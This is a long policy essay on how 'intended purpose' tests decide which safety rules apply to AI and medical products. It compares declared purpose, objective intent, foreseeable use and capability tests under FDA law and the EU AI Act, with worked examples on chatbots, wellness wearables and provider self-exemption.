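# When AI developers define their own product's purpose: declared use, foreseeable use and safety oversight

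## How a product's stated purpose decides which rules apply

Many safety laws have a purpose gate, a legal test that applies safety rules to a product only if its maker intends it for a listed use. If two companies sell wristbands with the same sensor and software, one for pacing a run and the other for detecting a heart disorder, only the second wristband is a medical device. Medical device law in the United States has such a gate. So does the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (AI), which puts its heaviest duties on systems for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants.

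A product's purpose is fairly easy to settle when it does one job, but a general chatbot does thousands, and its developer chooses which of them to advertise. CEE Legal Matters reported in *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* that the European concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law and fits poorly with systems such as ChatGPT, which have no specific purpose.

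Lawmakers can choose among several tests for deciding which rules apply to a product. One is declared purpose, the use that the developer states in labels, terms, instructions and advertising. This test gives the developer a large say in whether anyone checks the product. Another is objective intent, the purpose that a regulator or court infers from the claims, the design and the circumstances of sale, whatever the developer says it meant. A test of foreseeable use would cover anything a reasonable developer would expect people to do with the product, declared or not. A capability threshold would disregard use and depend on what the system can do, or on a proxy such as the computing power used to train it.

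### Two definitions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or meant to prevent, treat, ease or cure a disease. The definition also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body by means other than chemical action. The agency advises makers to define their product's intended use first and then compare it with the definition, so the maker describes the product's purpose before the regulator asks about it.

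Article 3(12) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The provider is the party that develops a system and places it on the market, while a deployer is a party that uses it professionally. All of these documents come from the provider, but they include more than the terms of service, so a claim in an advertisement counts as well as an exclusion in the small print.

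Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A use that the provider excludes from the intended purpose is therefore misuse, even if most customers bought the product for it. Each time a provider narrows the declared purpose, it turns some intended uses into foreseeable misuses.

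### Whether the rules apply, and how strict they are

A purpose gate determines whether a body of rules applies to a product. How much those rules require depends on the product's risk tier, the level of duties attached to it once the law has classified it. People often confuse these two questions, and American medical device law shows why they should be kept separate. A product that meets the definition of a device is placed in one of three classes. Class I devices are subject to general controls, class II devices are also subject to special controls, and class III devices normally need FDA approval before sale.

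In *United States v. an Undetermined Number of Unlabeled Cases* (1994), the 10th Circuit, a federal appeals court, answered the two questions differently for the same product. Clinical Reference Laboratory tested saliva and urine from life insurance applicants for HIV antibodies. It told applicants that the test was not a medical diagnosis and reported results only to the insurers, as "non-reactive" or "inconclusive". The FDA sought to seize the specimen containers as unapproved class III devices.

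The court ruled against the laboratory in holding that the containers were devices. It read "diagnosis" in its dictionary sense of identifying a disease from its signs and symptoms, and held that it did not matter whether treatment followed or whether the answer was conclusive. But it agreed with the laboratory that the containers needed no prior approval. They held samples just as such containers always had, so the new test did not move them into class III. One judge dissented from the ruling that the containers were devices, arguing that if an ordinary cup is a device because it carries a sample to the laboratory, the truck that takes it there must be one too.

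A third outcome is possible in the United States, where a product can meet the definition of a device without the regulator enforcing the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes how this works for low-risk software. Software for a healthy lifestyle in general is not a device. If its maker adds a few words of marketing that link that lifestyle to a lower risk of a chronic disease, the software meets the definition, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules.

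In Europe, whether the law covers a product and which tier the product falls into are nearly the same question. The AI Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on what the system is for, although the Act exempts systems for exclusively military use and for pure research. The Act places few demands on most providers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, shows the tiers as a pyramid whose lowest level, minimal or no risk, carries no regulation. The heavy duties apply to the high-risk tier: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and an assessment of conformity before sale. For most companies, then, a product's purpose matters mainly in deciding whether it falls into that tier.

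Article 6 of the Act opens the door in two ways:

- **Annex I.** The system is a product under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party assessment.
- **Annex III.** The system falls within one of the use cases that Annex III lists in sensitive areas.

Purpose matters again for Annex III systems, because a provider can remove a listed system from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk and either is "intended to perform a narrow procedural task" or meets one of three similar conditions. Systems that profile people always remain high-risk. The provider makes the assessment itself, documents it and registers the system. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, places the purpose "as specified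 by the provider" ahead of both routes.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Legislators postponed the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were running late. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

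The same regulation made purpose more important on the Annex I route. A component now has a "safety function" if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, and according to the recitals, the provider determines that purpose. Under another part of the definition, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its provider intended.

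### Where foreseeable misuse counts

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 13 requires the instructions to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances of misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires human oversight to cover both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. All three articles bind only the providers of systems that are already classified as high-risk.

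The provider of a tool sold for ranking job applicants must consider that some managers will also use it to decide whom to dismiss. The provider of a general writing assistant whose terms forbid ranking applicants can be just as sure that some managers will paste in CVs and request a ranking, but on the plain wording of the Act it has no duty to assess that risk. Two newer texts soften this difference. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat broadly marketed products as having a broad purpose, and the 2026 prohibitions on sexual imagery cover some foreseeable outputs.

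If a deployer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by supplying documentation and technical access. But under Article 25(2), it does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence excluding high-risk use can therefore shift the duties to the deployer and free the provider from helping with them.

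### One chatbot, four tests

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot as "not for diagnosis", much as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes that product as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A user uploads a blood test, and the chatbot explains which values are out of range and tells the user whether to see a doctor.

If declared purpose decides the matter, the chatbot falls outside medical device law, because its maker has disclaimed the one use that would bring it in. The result is the same in Europe. A medical product enters the EU AI Act's high-risk tier through Annex I, which lists the EU's medical device regulations, and those also depend on what the manufacturer intends. The company must keep its marketing consistent with its disclaimer, though, because an advertisement in which the chatbot detects someone's anaemia would also count as part of the declared purpose.

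The chatbot probably falls under FDA authority because of its objective intent. The company built a feature that takes one person's laboratory values and returns advice about that person's health, which is close to diagnosis as the 10th Circuit understood the word. The chatbot's other uses, such as writing poems and planning holidays, do not help the company's case, because a single diagnostic function can be enough for FDA authority, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* points out. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but the FDA's *Step 6*, part of an online guide for developers, limits that exemption to software for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states more directly that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

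Even so, the FDA might never contact the company. The agency does not intend to enforce its rules for some software functions, including symptom checklists that offer "advice on when to consult a health care professional". The chatbot gives that kind of advice, but it works from laboratory values rather than a checklist of symptoms, so it is uncertain whether the agency would be as lenient with it.

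Foreseeable use is the easiest to establish. People will upload their test results and act on the answer, and they were already doing so with ChatGPT before OpenAI built a feature for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). A "not for diagnosis" disclaimer doesn't help the developer here. If anything, it shows that the developer foresaw that somebody would try to use the product for diagnosis.

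A capability test based on skill at interpreting medical results would cover the chatbot, but also every other model with that skill, including one sold only for writing software. The AI Act already regulates general-purpose models by capability. Its definition covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". However, the Act's duties for these models apply to the underlying model, and meeting them would not make the chatbot a high-risk system. A threshold based on training compute also would not measure the quality of the chatbot's advice on blood tests.

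### What a disclaimer is worth

A developer whose product sits near the line can estimate the value of declaring it out of scope. Let *C* be the compliance cost it saves, *p* the chance that a regulator reclassifies the product, *F* the penalty if that happens, and *L* the sales it loses because its wording has to promise less. Declaring the product out of scope pays when

*C* > *p* × *F* + *L*

European law gives some idea of *F*. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, a provider faces a fine if it misclassified a system as not high-risk "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A provider without that motive faces a fine if it then fails to bring the system into compliance in time. CEE Legal Matters reports that fines for breaching the duties of high-risk providers are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The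 same article gives evidence on *L*. According to a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, the most advanced corporate buyers already examine acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences, so excluding a use can lose a provider the sale. Some providers have still excluded high-risk uses in their terms.

In a purely illustrative example, a company with a turnover of €400 million uses a disclaimer to stay out of scope. This saves it €4 million in compliance work but loses it €1 million in sales and carries a 5% risk of reclassification. Reclassification would cost it €19 million, made up of the maximum fine of €15 million and the €4 million of compliance work it had tried to avoid. The disclaimer's expected cost is therefore €1.95 million, less than the €4 million it saves. The company would break even if the risk of reclassification were about 16%.

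The result depends on the company's size. With a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million, the right-hand side rises to €4.2 million, and the company is slightly better off complying. The European Union's 2026 amendments apply the lower of the two ceilings to small mid-cap companies, the group just above small and medium-sized enterprises. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is €3 million, and with the other figures unchanged, it is better off using the disclaimer until the risk of reclassification reaches about 43%.

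These calculations leave out lawsuits and damage to reputation, and they assume the maximum fine, which a regulator may not impose. They also treat *p* and *L* as independent, although the two are related. A company can keep its sales up by disclaiming a use in the terms and hinting at it in advertisements, but those hints are evidence that raises the chance of reclassification. How much they raise it depends on the legal test. If regulators must accept the declaration as written, *p* stays close to zero however the product sells. If they may infer purpose from conduct, each advertisement that hints at the use raises *p*. Under a test of foreseeable use or capability, the wording of the declaration no longer decides whether the product is in scope, so the developer has little to gain by weakening it.

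## The case for following the developer's declared purpose

Supporters of this approach argue that the law should classify a product by its declared purpose and hold the developer to that declaration. This rule rewards careful wording, but they think the alternatives would be worse. They give four reasons. First, nobody can judge whether a product is safe without knowing what it is for. Second, almost every useful tool has some dangerous use, so a law that counted possible uses would cover nearly everything. Third, developers need to know their duties before launch, when the planned use is the only one anyone can point to. Fourth, someone who uses a product for a new purpose has chosen the new risk and should be responsible for it.

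Rule-makers in the United States and the European Union moved towards this position in 2026. In January the FDA rewrote its policies on wellness products and on software that advises doctors. In July the European Union gave the provider's stated purpose more weight in the AI Act. None of these rules relies on the declaration alone, and their other conditions suggest where the drafters thought the argument was weak.

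### Testing against a stated use

A regulator cannot tell whether diagnostic software is accurate enough until somebody specifies which patients it will be used on and what decision depends on the result. Suppose the software detects a disease in 95% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, about 89% of the people it flags are ill. If the same software screens the general public, of whom 1% have the disease, only about 16% of the people it flags are ill.

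The FDA applies this reasoning in its guidance on decision-support software. It recommends that makers name the intended user and patient population, and describe their data well enough for doctors to judge whether the data represent their patients.

The premise is sound, but it does not establish who should define the use. Regulators crash-test cars at speeds the manufacturers did not choose. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate foreseeable misuse as well as declared uses. The premise is also hard to apply to general chatbots, because a description such as "a helpful assistant" gives an examiner almost nothing to test.

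Supporters can make the more modest argument that no developer can test thousands of uses before launch, and that a declaration at least identifies the few that the developer has prepared for. This is a good reason to test the declared uses first, but a popular undeclared use may carry more risk than any of them.

### Ordinary tools and the wellness policy

The same technology can be medical or not depending on what people use it for. The FDA's decision-support guidance gives the example of software that analyses retinal images to control entry to a building, which is not a medical device. Software that searched the same images for signs of disease would be one. People can also use a spreadsheet to rank job applicants or a notes app to store drug doses. If any possible dangerous use triggered the strictest duties, regulators would have no way to set priorities.

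The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy reissued on 6 January, puts this premise into practice. It covers products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low risk to users and other people. The agency "does not intend to examine" such products to find out whether they are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the rules on registration, premarket notification, labelling, manufacturing quality and incident reporting.

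The wellness factor depends largely on claims. A maker may promise help with weight, fitness, stress, sleep, mental acuity, self-esteem or sexual function, as long as it mentions no disease. It may also mention a chronic disease that a healthy lifestyle is known to affect, but only by saying that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. For example, a maker can say that an app for tracking sleep and exercise may help people live well with anxiety, as part of a healthy lifestyle. If the maker says that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer applies.

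The risk factor disqualifies a product, whatever its maker claims, if the product pierces the skin or mucous membranes, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as lasers or radiation, that may endanger people without specific controls. This rules out tanning lamps, because ultraviolet light can cause skin cancer. It also rules out a laser sold to improve people's confidence in their appearance, because the laser can burn skin and eyes, even though the FDA accepts that the claim itself is about wellness.

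Under a passage added in the 2026 version, non-invasive sensors, such as the optical sensor in a watch, may estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability and still count as wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law firm's analysis, conclude that the change "guts" the FDA's earlier warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP over a blood pressure feature.

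Several conditions apply to these sensors:

- The product must be non-invasive, and it must not use a technology that needs specific safety controls.
- The maker must not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, or as a substitute for a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs must not prompt or guide specific clinical action.
- It must not show values that mimic clinical ones unless the maker has validated them.

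The conditions also cover advertising and the user interface. A product falls outside the policy if its screen shows a diagnostic threshold or its accuracy is described as "medical grade". In the FDA's examples, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and validated blood pressure qualifies unless any claim about it implies medical use. A sensor for elite athletes that measures electrolytes, lactate and haemoglobin also qualifies, with a disclaimer against diagnosis. A glucose monitor that uses microneedles does not qualify because it pierces the skin, even though its maker warns diabetics not to use it.

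Supporters of declared purpose can cite these conditions against the charge that a declaration is only paperwork, because a maker has to build a less medical product to stay within the policy. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises clients to align the claims, the user experience and the marketing with wellness, and to avoid features that could imply diagnosis.

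But a less medical product is not always a safer one. When a reading falls outside the range for wellness use, a wellness product may tell the user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it must not call the reading abnormal, name a disease or show a clinical threshold. A watch that detects very high blood pressure could therefore suggest a visit to the doctor without explaining why. Its maker would keep the exemption by withholding the fact that the user most needs. Gonzalez and Newberger expect such unexplained advice to confuse consumers.

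The risk factor also protects people better from hardware than from software, because its questions concern needles, implants and lasers and so rarely rule out an app. One of the FDA's examples is software that records workouts to help users maintain good cardiovascular health. The agency acknowledges that the software may be inaccurate, but finds that it poses no safety risk without disease claims. The maker's claims therefore affect how the FDA judges a product's risk as well as its purpose.

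That seems reasonable for a workout log but is less reassuring for blood pressure, where a false normal reading might lead someone to stop taking their tablets. The policy requires validated values, but it accepts the manufacturer's own testing, and the agency may never see the results because it does not plan to examine these products.

### Software that advises doctors

The exemption for clinical decision support software, which Congress created in 2016, gives supporters a better example. Software escapes the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, and Congress wrote all of them in terms of what the software is intended to do:

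1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from sensor systems.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Here the declared purpose puts a trained person between the software and the patient. That person can notice errors a consumer would miss, which justifies lighter rules in a way that a wellness label does not. Software that advises patients fails the third criterion because it lacks this check.

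The FDA relaxed its reading of the criteria on January 6, 2026, and again in a reissued version on January 29. In 2022 it had treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer rather than a list of options. It still says such software fails the third criterion, but it will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

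The FDA's examples show that a small change to a program can determine whether the agency oversees it. The FDA will leave alone a program that predicts the risk of future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The program remains under FDA oversight if it also uses genetic data whose relevance is not established, or if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

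At FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that the 24-hour version leaves doctors too little time to consider the basis of the prediction, but that not every prediction about the next 24 hours would fail. He also said that software built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

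The approach is most open to criticism on the fourth criterion, which concerns how far the maker intends doctors to rely on the software. Patients are affected by how far doctors actually rely on it. At the same briefing, FDA staff described automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, and noted that it grows when time is short. The agency therefore considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, and it may ask for usability testing if the software's status is in doubt. However, it has no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would show that doctors can review the advice independently.

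Congress did not fully trust declared purpose either. The exemption does not cover software that meets the criteria for class III, the most strictly regulated class of device. The health secretary can also end the exemption for a software function, after public comment, if the secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Many in the industry wanted a broader exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version included the current chairman of the Senate health committee. They argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote and held back useful software. FDA Commissioner Makary said the January revisions were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency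 had often been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them, even when a doctor reads them first.

### Knowing the duties before launch

Some practical evidence supports the need for predictable duties. Large companies such as Apple, Garmin and Google sold watches with unregulated heart rate monitors for years. In the experience of Gonzalez and Newberger, smaller and more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products and learned that theirs were medical devices, because they measured physiological parameters. Asking the regulator therefore put companies at a disadvantage. A published policy on declared purpose lets both kinds of company work out for themselves whether a product is a medical device.

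European legislators gave the same reason when they amended the AI Act in July. They wrote in recital 7 of the amending regulation that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply and risked extending the high-risk tier too far. Whether a component performs a "safety function" now depends on its purpose "as determined by the provider". Software that only assists users, optimises performance, makes a service more efficient, automates a task or adds convenience does not perform a safety function. Software is also not a safety component merely because it is part of a regulated product.

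Under the change, lift software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but software that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten waiting times does not, because its purpose is efficiency. If a fault in the scheduling software could make a lift move with its doors open, however, Article 6(1b), added by the same regulation, would make the software a safety component despite its purpose, because its failure would endanger people. The provider's statement therefore determines whether a component is a safety component only when its failure would not endanger anyone.

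Predictability is a strong argument against rules that depend on actual use, because a developer cannot know before launch what its customers will do. It is a weaker argument against rules based on training compute, which a developer can measure before release, or on a list of functions that trigger duties, which a regulator can publish.

Declared-purpose rules are not always predictable either. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA's wellness policy allows clinical values that the maker has validated, but elsewhere forbids clinical thresholds and refers to separate, undefined ranges "appropriate for general wellness use". The National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one. Where the agency has only chosen not to enforce the rules, it can also reverse that decision.

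### How a provider exempts its own system

The AI Act goes furthest in trusting the provider with systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III, such as hiring and education. A provider can take such a system out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of the four conditions in *Article 6*:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
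- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing the wording of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A tool that checks whether a teacher has graded inconsistently could qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents that an official will read.

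The provider must first check whether the system does profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, health, behaviour or similar traits. Profiling rules out the exemption, so providers of most tools that score job applicants cannot claim it, even if they describe the tool's role as minor.

A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and give it to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database under Article 49(2). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but Parliament and the member states kept it. The European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22 of the July regulation, but simplifies what providers must submit.

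The simplification removed the most informative entry, which an older text, Statewatch's *Annex II*, describes as "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still requires a provider to name itself and the system, and to state the system's intended purpose, its status and the condition on which the exemption relies. It no longer requires a list of the member states where the provider sells the system. A journalist or rejected applicant who searches the database can learn that a provider claims a "narrow procedural task", but not why the provider thinks the system qualifies.

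The European Commission's *Article 49* puts entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, the provider does not have to record which condition it relies on.

No authority approves an exemption in advance. Under Article 80, a national market surveillance authority evaluates a self-exempted system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. If the evaluation confirms this, the authority orders the provider to comply within a set period. It also informs the Commission and the other member states if the system is used outside its country. The provider must correct every such system it has supplied in the EU. If the provider does not comply in time, the authority can fine it and restrict the system or withdraw it from the market.

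But a provider that corrects its system in time pays no fine if it made an honest mistake, or if the authority cannot prove that it meant to avoid the rules. In the earlier calculation of what a disclaimer is worth, the company with a turnover of €400 million would then avoid the €15 million fine and face only the €4 million of compliance work that it had postponed. The risk of reclassification at which the company breaks even on the disclaimer rises from about 16% to 75%.

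Supporters can reply that fining honest mistakes would push providers to register harmless systems as high-risk, which would waste money and make the dangerous systems harder to find. They can add that a provider knows its system better than an authority does. Both points have some force, but they depend on authorities finding the unjustified exemptions. Article 80 suggests using the database to choose what to check, and the July regulation made the database less useful for this. No enforcement record exists yet, because the classification rules for these systems do not apply until December 2027.

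### When somebody else changes the purpose

Suppose a bank buys a general text model and uses it to score loan applicants. The bank knows who the applicants are, sets the score they need and profits from the result, while the model's developer may not know about the scoring. It seems fair for the bank to answer for it. The AI Act makes the bank responsible through Article 25(1)(c), its rule on changes of purpose, which also covers general-purpose systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company can also take on the provider's role by rebranding a system or substantially modifying it.

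The bank may lack the information it needs to comply, because it did not train the model and may not know its weaknesses. The original provider must therefore supply documentation and technical access, and disclose known limitations and failure modes. The European Union's July regulation added fines for providers that refuse. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that these duties may apply to companies with no high-risk business of their own, and asks for clearer limits on the duties.

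Yet the original provider can escape this duty with one sentence ruling out high-risk use. According to the law firm Freshfields, however, the Commission's draft guidelines state that a provider cannot keep its own system out of the high-risk tier merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) advises providers to make contracts and promotional material consistent, because a mismatch could put a system in the high-risk tier by accident. But a provider whose materials consistently exclude high-risk use can leave the bank with all the duties of a provider and little of the information needed to fulfil them.

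Shifting responsibility also requires somebody who can take it on. A bank that repurposes an AI system has lawyers and engineers who can do this. A person who asks a general chatbot about a lump in their neck also gives it a new purpose if its maker sells it only for writing and research. But the Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, and it would be absurd to expect this person to carry out a conformity assessment, so nobody takes over the provider's duties. Making the repurposer responsible works best for products sold to businesses and gives little protection to consumers, who are the main users of general chatbots.

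### Mental health chatbots

Opponents of regulating chatbots as medical devices rely heavily on declared purpose. An FDA advisory committee discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, and Reason's opinion article *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues that regulating them as devices would be a mistake. These chatbots offer coping skills, mindfulness exercises and ways of reframing thoughts in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, but their makers do not claim to diagnose or treat any condition. Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, told the FDA that its aim is "general wellness". The article contrasts such products with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that their makers market as treatments and the FDA regulates as devices.

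The article's argument about access deserves weight. Millions of Americans live where mental health professionals are scarce, and a chatbot is cheap and available at night. Device rules would add costs and might drive some products off the market. If many users would realistically get no help otherwise, a regulator has to count the harm of removing a chatbot as well as the harm it might cause.

However, the article's evidence for these benefits makes its legal argument harder to accept. It reports that Therabot, another mental health chatbot, reduced depressive symptoms by 51% and many users' anxiety from moderate to mild. Those are the results one would look for in a treatment. The article argues that a chatbot can be "therapeutic" without delivering what the FDA considers treatment, but that distinction depends almost entirely on what the maker claims.

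The article also cites a ten-week study by the makers of Ash, in which 72% of users reported less loneliness and 75% reported more social support. Loneliness is not a disease, so these figures fit a wellness purpose better than a medical one. On their own, they do not show how many users would have improved without the app.

Under a strict declared-purpose rule, a company that advertised its chatbot as reducing depressive symptoms by 51% would be selling a medical device. If the company promised only "support", the same chatbot would be a wellness product, even though people with depression would have the same reasons to use it.

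## The case for inferring purpose from marketing, design and conduct

A company can delete a claim about depression from its advertisements without changing its chatbot or people's reasons for using it. American drug and device law addresses this through the doctrine of objective intent, which treats the company's stated purpose for its product as one piece of evidence among others. Supporters of this approach agree that purpose should determine which rules apply, and object only to letting the developer alone decide what that purpose is.

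### What counts as evidence

Two almost identical FDA regulations contain the doctrine, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices. The device version, available in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Three kinds of evidence can show that intent: their expressions, the design or composition of the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. The FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2020), the proposal behind the current wording, has examples of each:

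- Expressions include labels, advertisements and spoken statements, but also hints, such as the product name "e-Cialis" or advice to take a product 30 to 45 minutes before sex.
- Coffee that contains sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, shows a drug use through its composition. A stent, a tube that holds open a passage in the body, can show an undeclared use through its design if its size suits a different procedure from the one its maker names.
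- The circumstances of distribution can be as plain as selling balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert. They can also be a company's repeated visits and free samples to a doctor whose patients fall outside the group that the FDA approved the product for.

In one design example, a device includes software with a diagnostic function, but the maker's stated purpose leaves out diagnosis. The function is evidence against the stated purpose.

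A product's purpose can be proved without showing what an executive privately thought. In two criminal trials that the FDA cites, judges told jurors to decide, from all the relevant information, what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended. One judge added that jurors were not bound by the seller's own claims if other evidence conflicted with them. A single piece of evidence may establish intent, or several weaker pieces may establish it together.

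Some evidence is too weak by itself to establish a new use for an approved product. The FDA mentions a chief executive's slide that projects sales from an unapproved use that doctors already regard as standard care. It also mentions a corporate social media account that follows a charity for patients with a rare disease, even if the company is testing a product for that disease.

### Why the FDA looks beyond claims

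Several commenters on the proposed rule wanted the FDA to consider only, or mainly, a company's promotional claims. The agency refused in its final rule, *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021). It quoted the four dissenting justices in a 2000 Supreme Court tobacco case, who pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority in that case left the question open.

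The agency's practical argument is stronger. A company could escape a claims-only test by making no claims or by making false ones, and sellers have tried both, for example by labelling synthetic drugs as incense or bath salts. The FDA also distinguished products by what they do. Honey has no therapeutic effect, so it becomes a drug only through its seller's claims, whereas a product that does affect the body can be a drug even if its seller claims nothing. A chatbot that can interpret a blood test is more like the second product, because its behaviour is evidence of its purpose regardless of how it is advertised.

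Sources disagree about how often this wider evidence decides cases. The National Law Review reports that courts have determined intended use from the maker's promotional claims, with very limited exceptions in cases with unusual facts. In response to a similar argument, the FDA said that very few courts, if any, have excluded other evidence because it was not promotional. Both can be right, because judges accept evidence of design and conduct but in most cases also have claims to rely on. The law is therefore less tested for a company that makes no suspicious claims.

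One commenter suggested that the FDA could leave such products on the market and manage their risks by collecting reports of harm and describing the risks on the label. The agency answered that Congress created review before sale because enforcement after sale does not stop people from being harmed first. This is a good argument for a purpose gate, but it also shows a limitation of objective intent. A regulator can examine a product's design and marketing plans before launch, but most evidence about how the company sells it and who buys it appears later.

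### Design as evidence

The 2021 rule added the words "design or composition" to the regulations. The FDA maintained that it had always considered such evidence, but lawyers for manufacturers noticed the change. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes "Intended Use" Regulations* (2021) says the wording may give the agency a new enforcement tool. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) notes the agency's statement that it may use design to decide whether a product is meant to affect "the structure or any function of the body". Many products that are not sold as medical have such effects. The FDA's example is a "therapeutic massager" that uses ultrasonic waves, which act on underlying tissue rather than physically massaging it.

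Some manufacturers feared that the rule would discourage products with several uses. In response, the FDA gave the example of device software with a built-in but locked function. The agency may not examine that function when it reviews the device before sale, but the maker must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can better exclude a use by designing the product to refuse it than by writing a disclaimer. Designing a chatbot to reliably refuse to interpret blood tests supports the claim that it is not for diagnosis, while letting it interpret them with a disclaimer contradicts that claim.

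In *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, a commentary from a law firm that represents manufacturers, Shapiro (2021) objects that design evidence can be unfair to a company whose device the FDA has already reviewed. Under the statute, the agency must judge such a device by its proposed labelling. If the agency thinks the design invites a harmful off-label use, it may demand a warning but not authorisation for that use. Shapiro thinks it would be wrong for the FDA to clear a device and later treat the same design as proof of an illegal purpose. When a commenter raised this provision, the FDA replied only that its application was beyond the scope of the rule.

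The objection seems fair for reviewed devices. It doesn't help a general chatbot maker that has never submitted its product for review, because the agency has accepted neither the design nor the labelling.

### The dispute over knowledge

For decades, both regulations ended by saying that if a manufacturer knew its product would be used for something other than what it was offered for, the manufacturer had to provide adequate labelling for that use. This alarmed drug companies, because doctors often prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. Such off-label use is generally legal.

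The companies told the FDA that, under the sentence, a company could break the law merely by learning that doctors were prescribing its product off-label. The company would then have to add directions for that use to the label. Those directions would legally make the product a new drug, which is illegal to sell without approval.

In September 2015 the FDA proposed deleting the sentence. In January 2017 it issued a final rule that instead rewrote the sentence to require a company to provide labelling if "the totality of the evidence" showed that it objectively intended the other use. Industry groups petitioned against the rule in February, arguing that it created a new, unsupported legal standard without fair notice. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*, the agency delayed the rule by a month and a half, then by a year, and then indefinitely in March 2018. It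 started again with the 2020 proposal and issued a final rule in August 2021.

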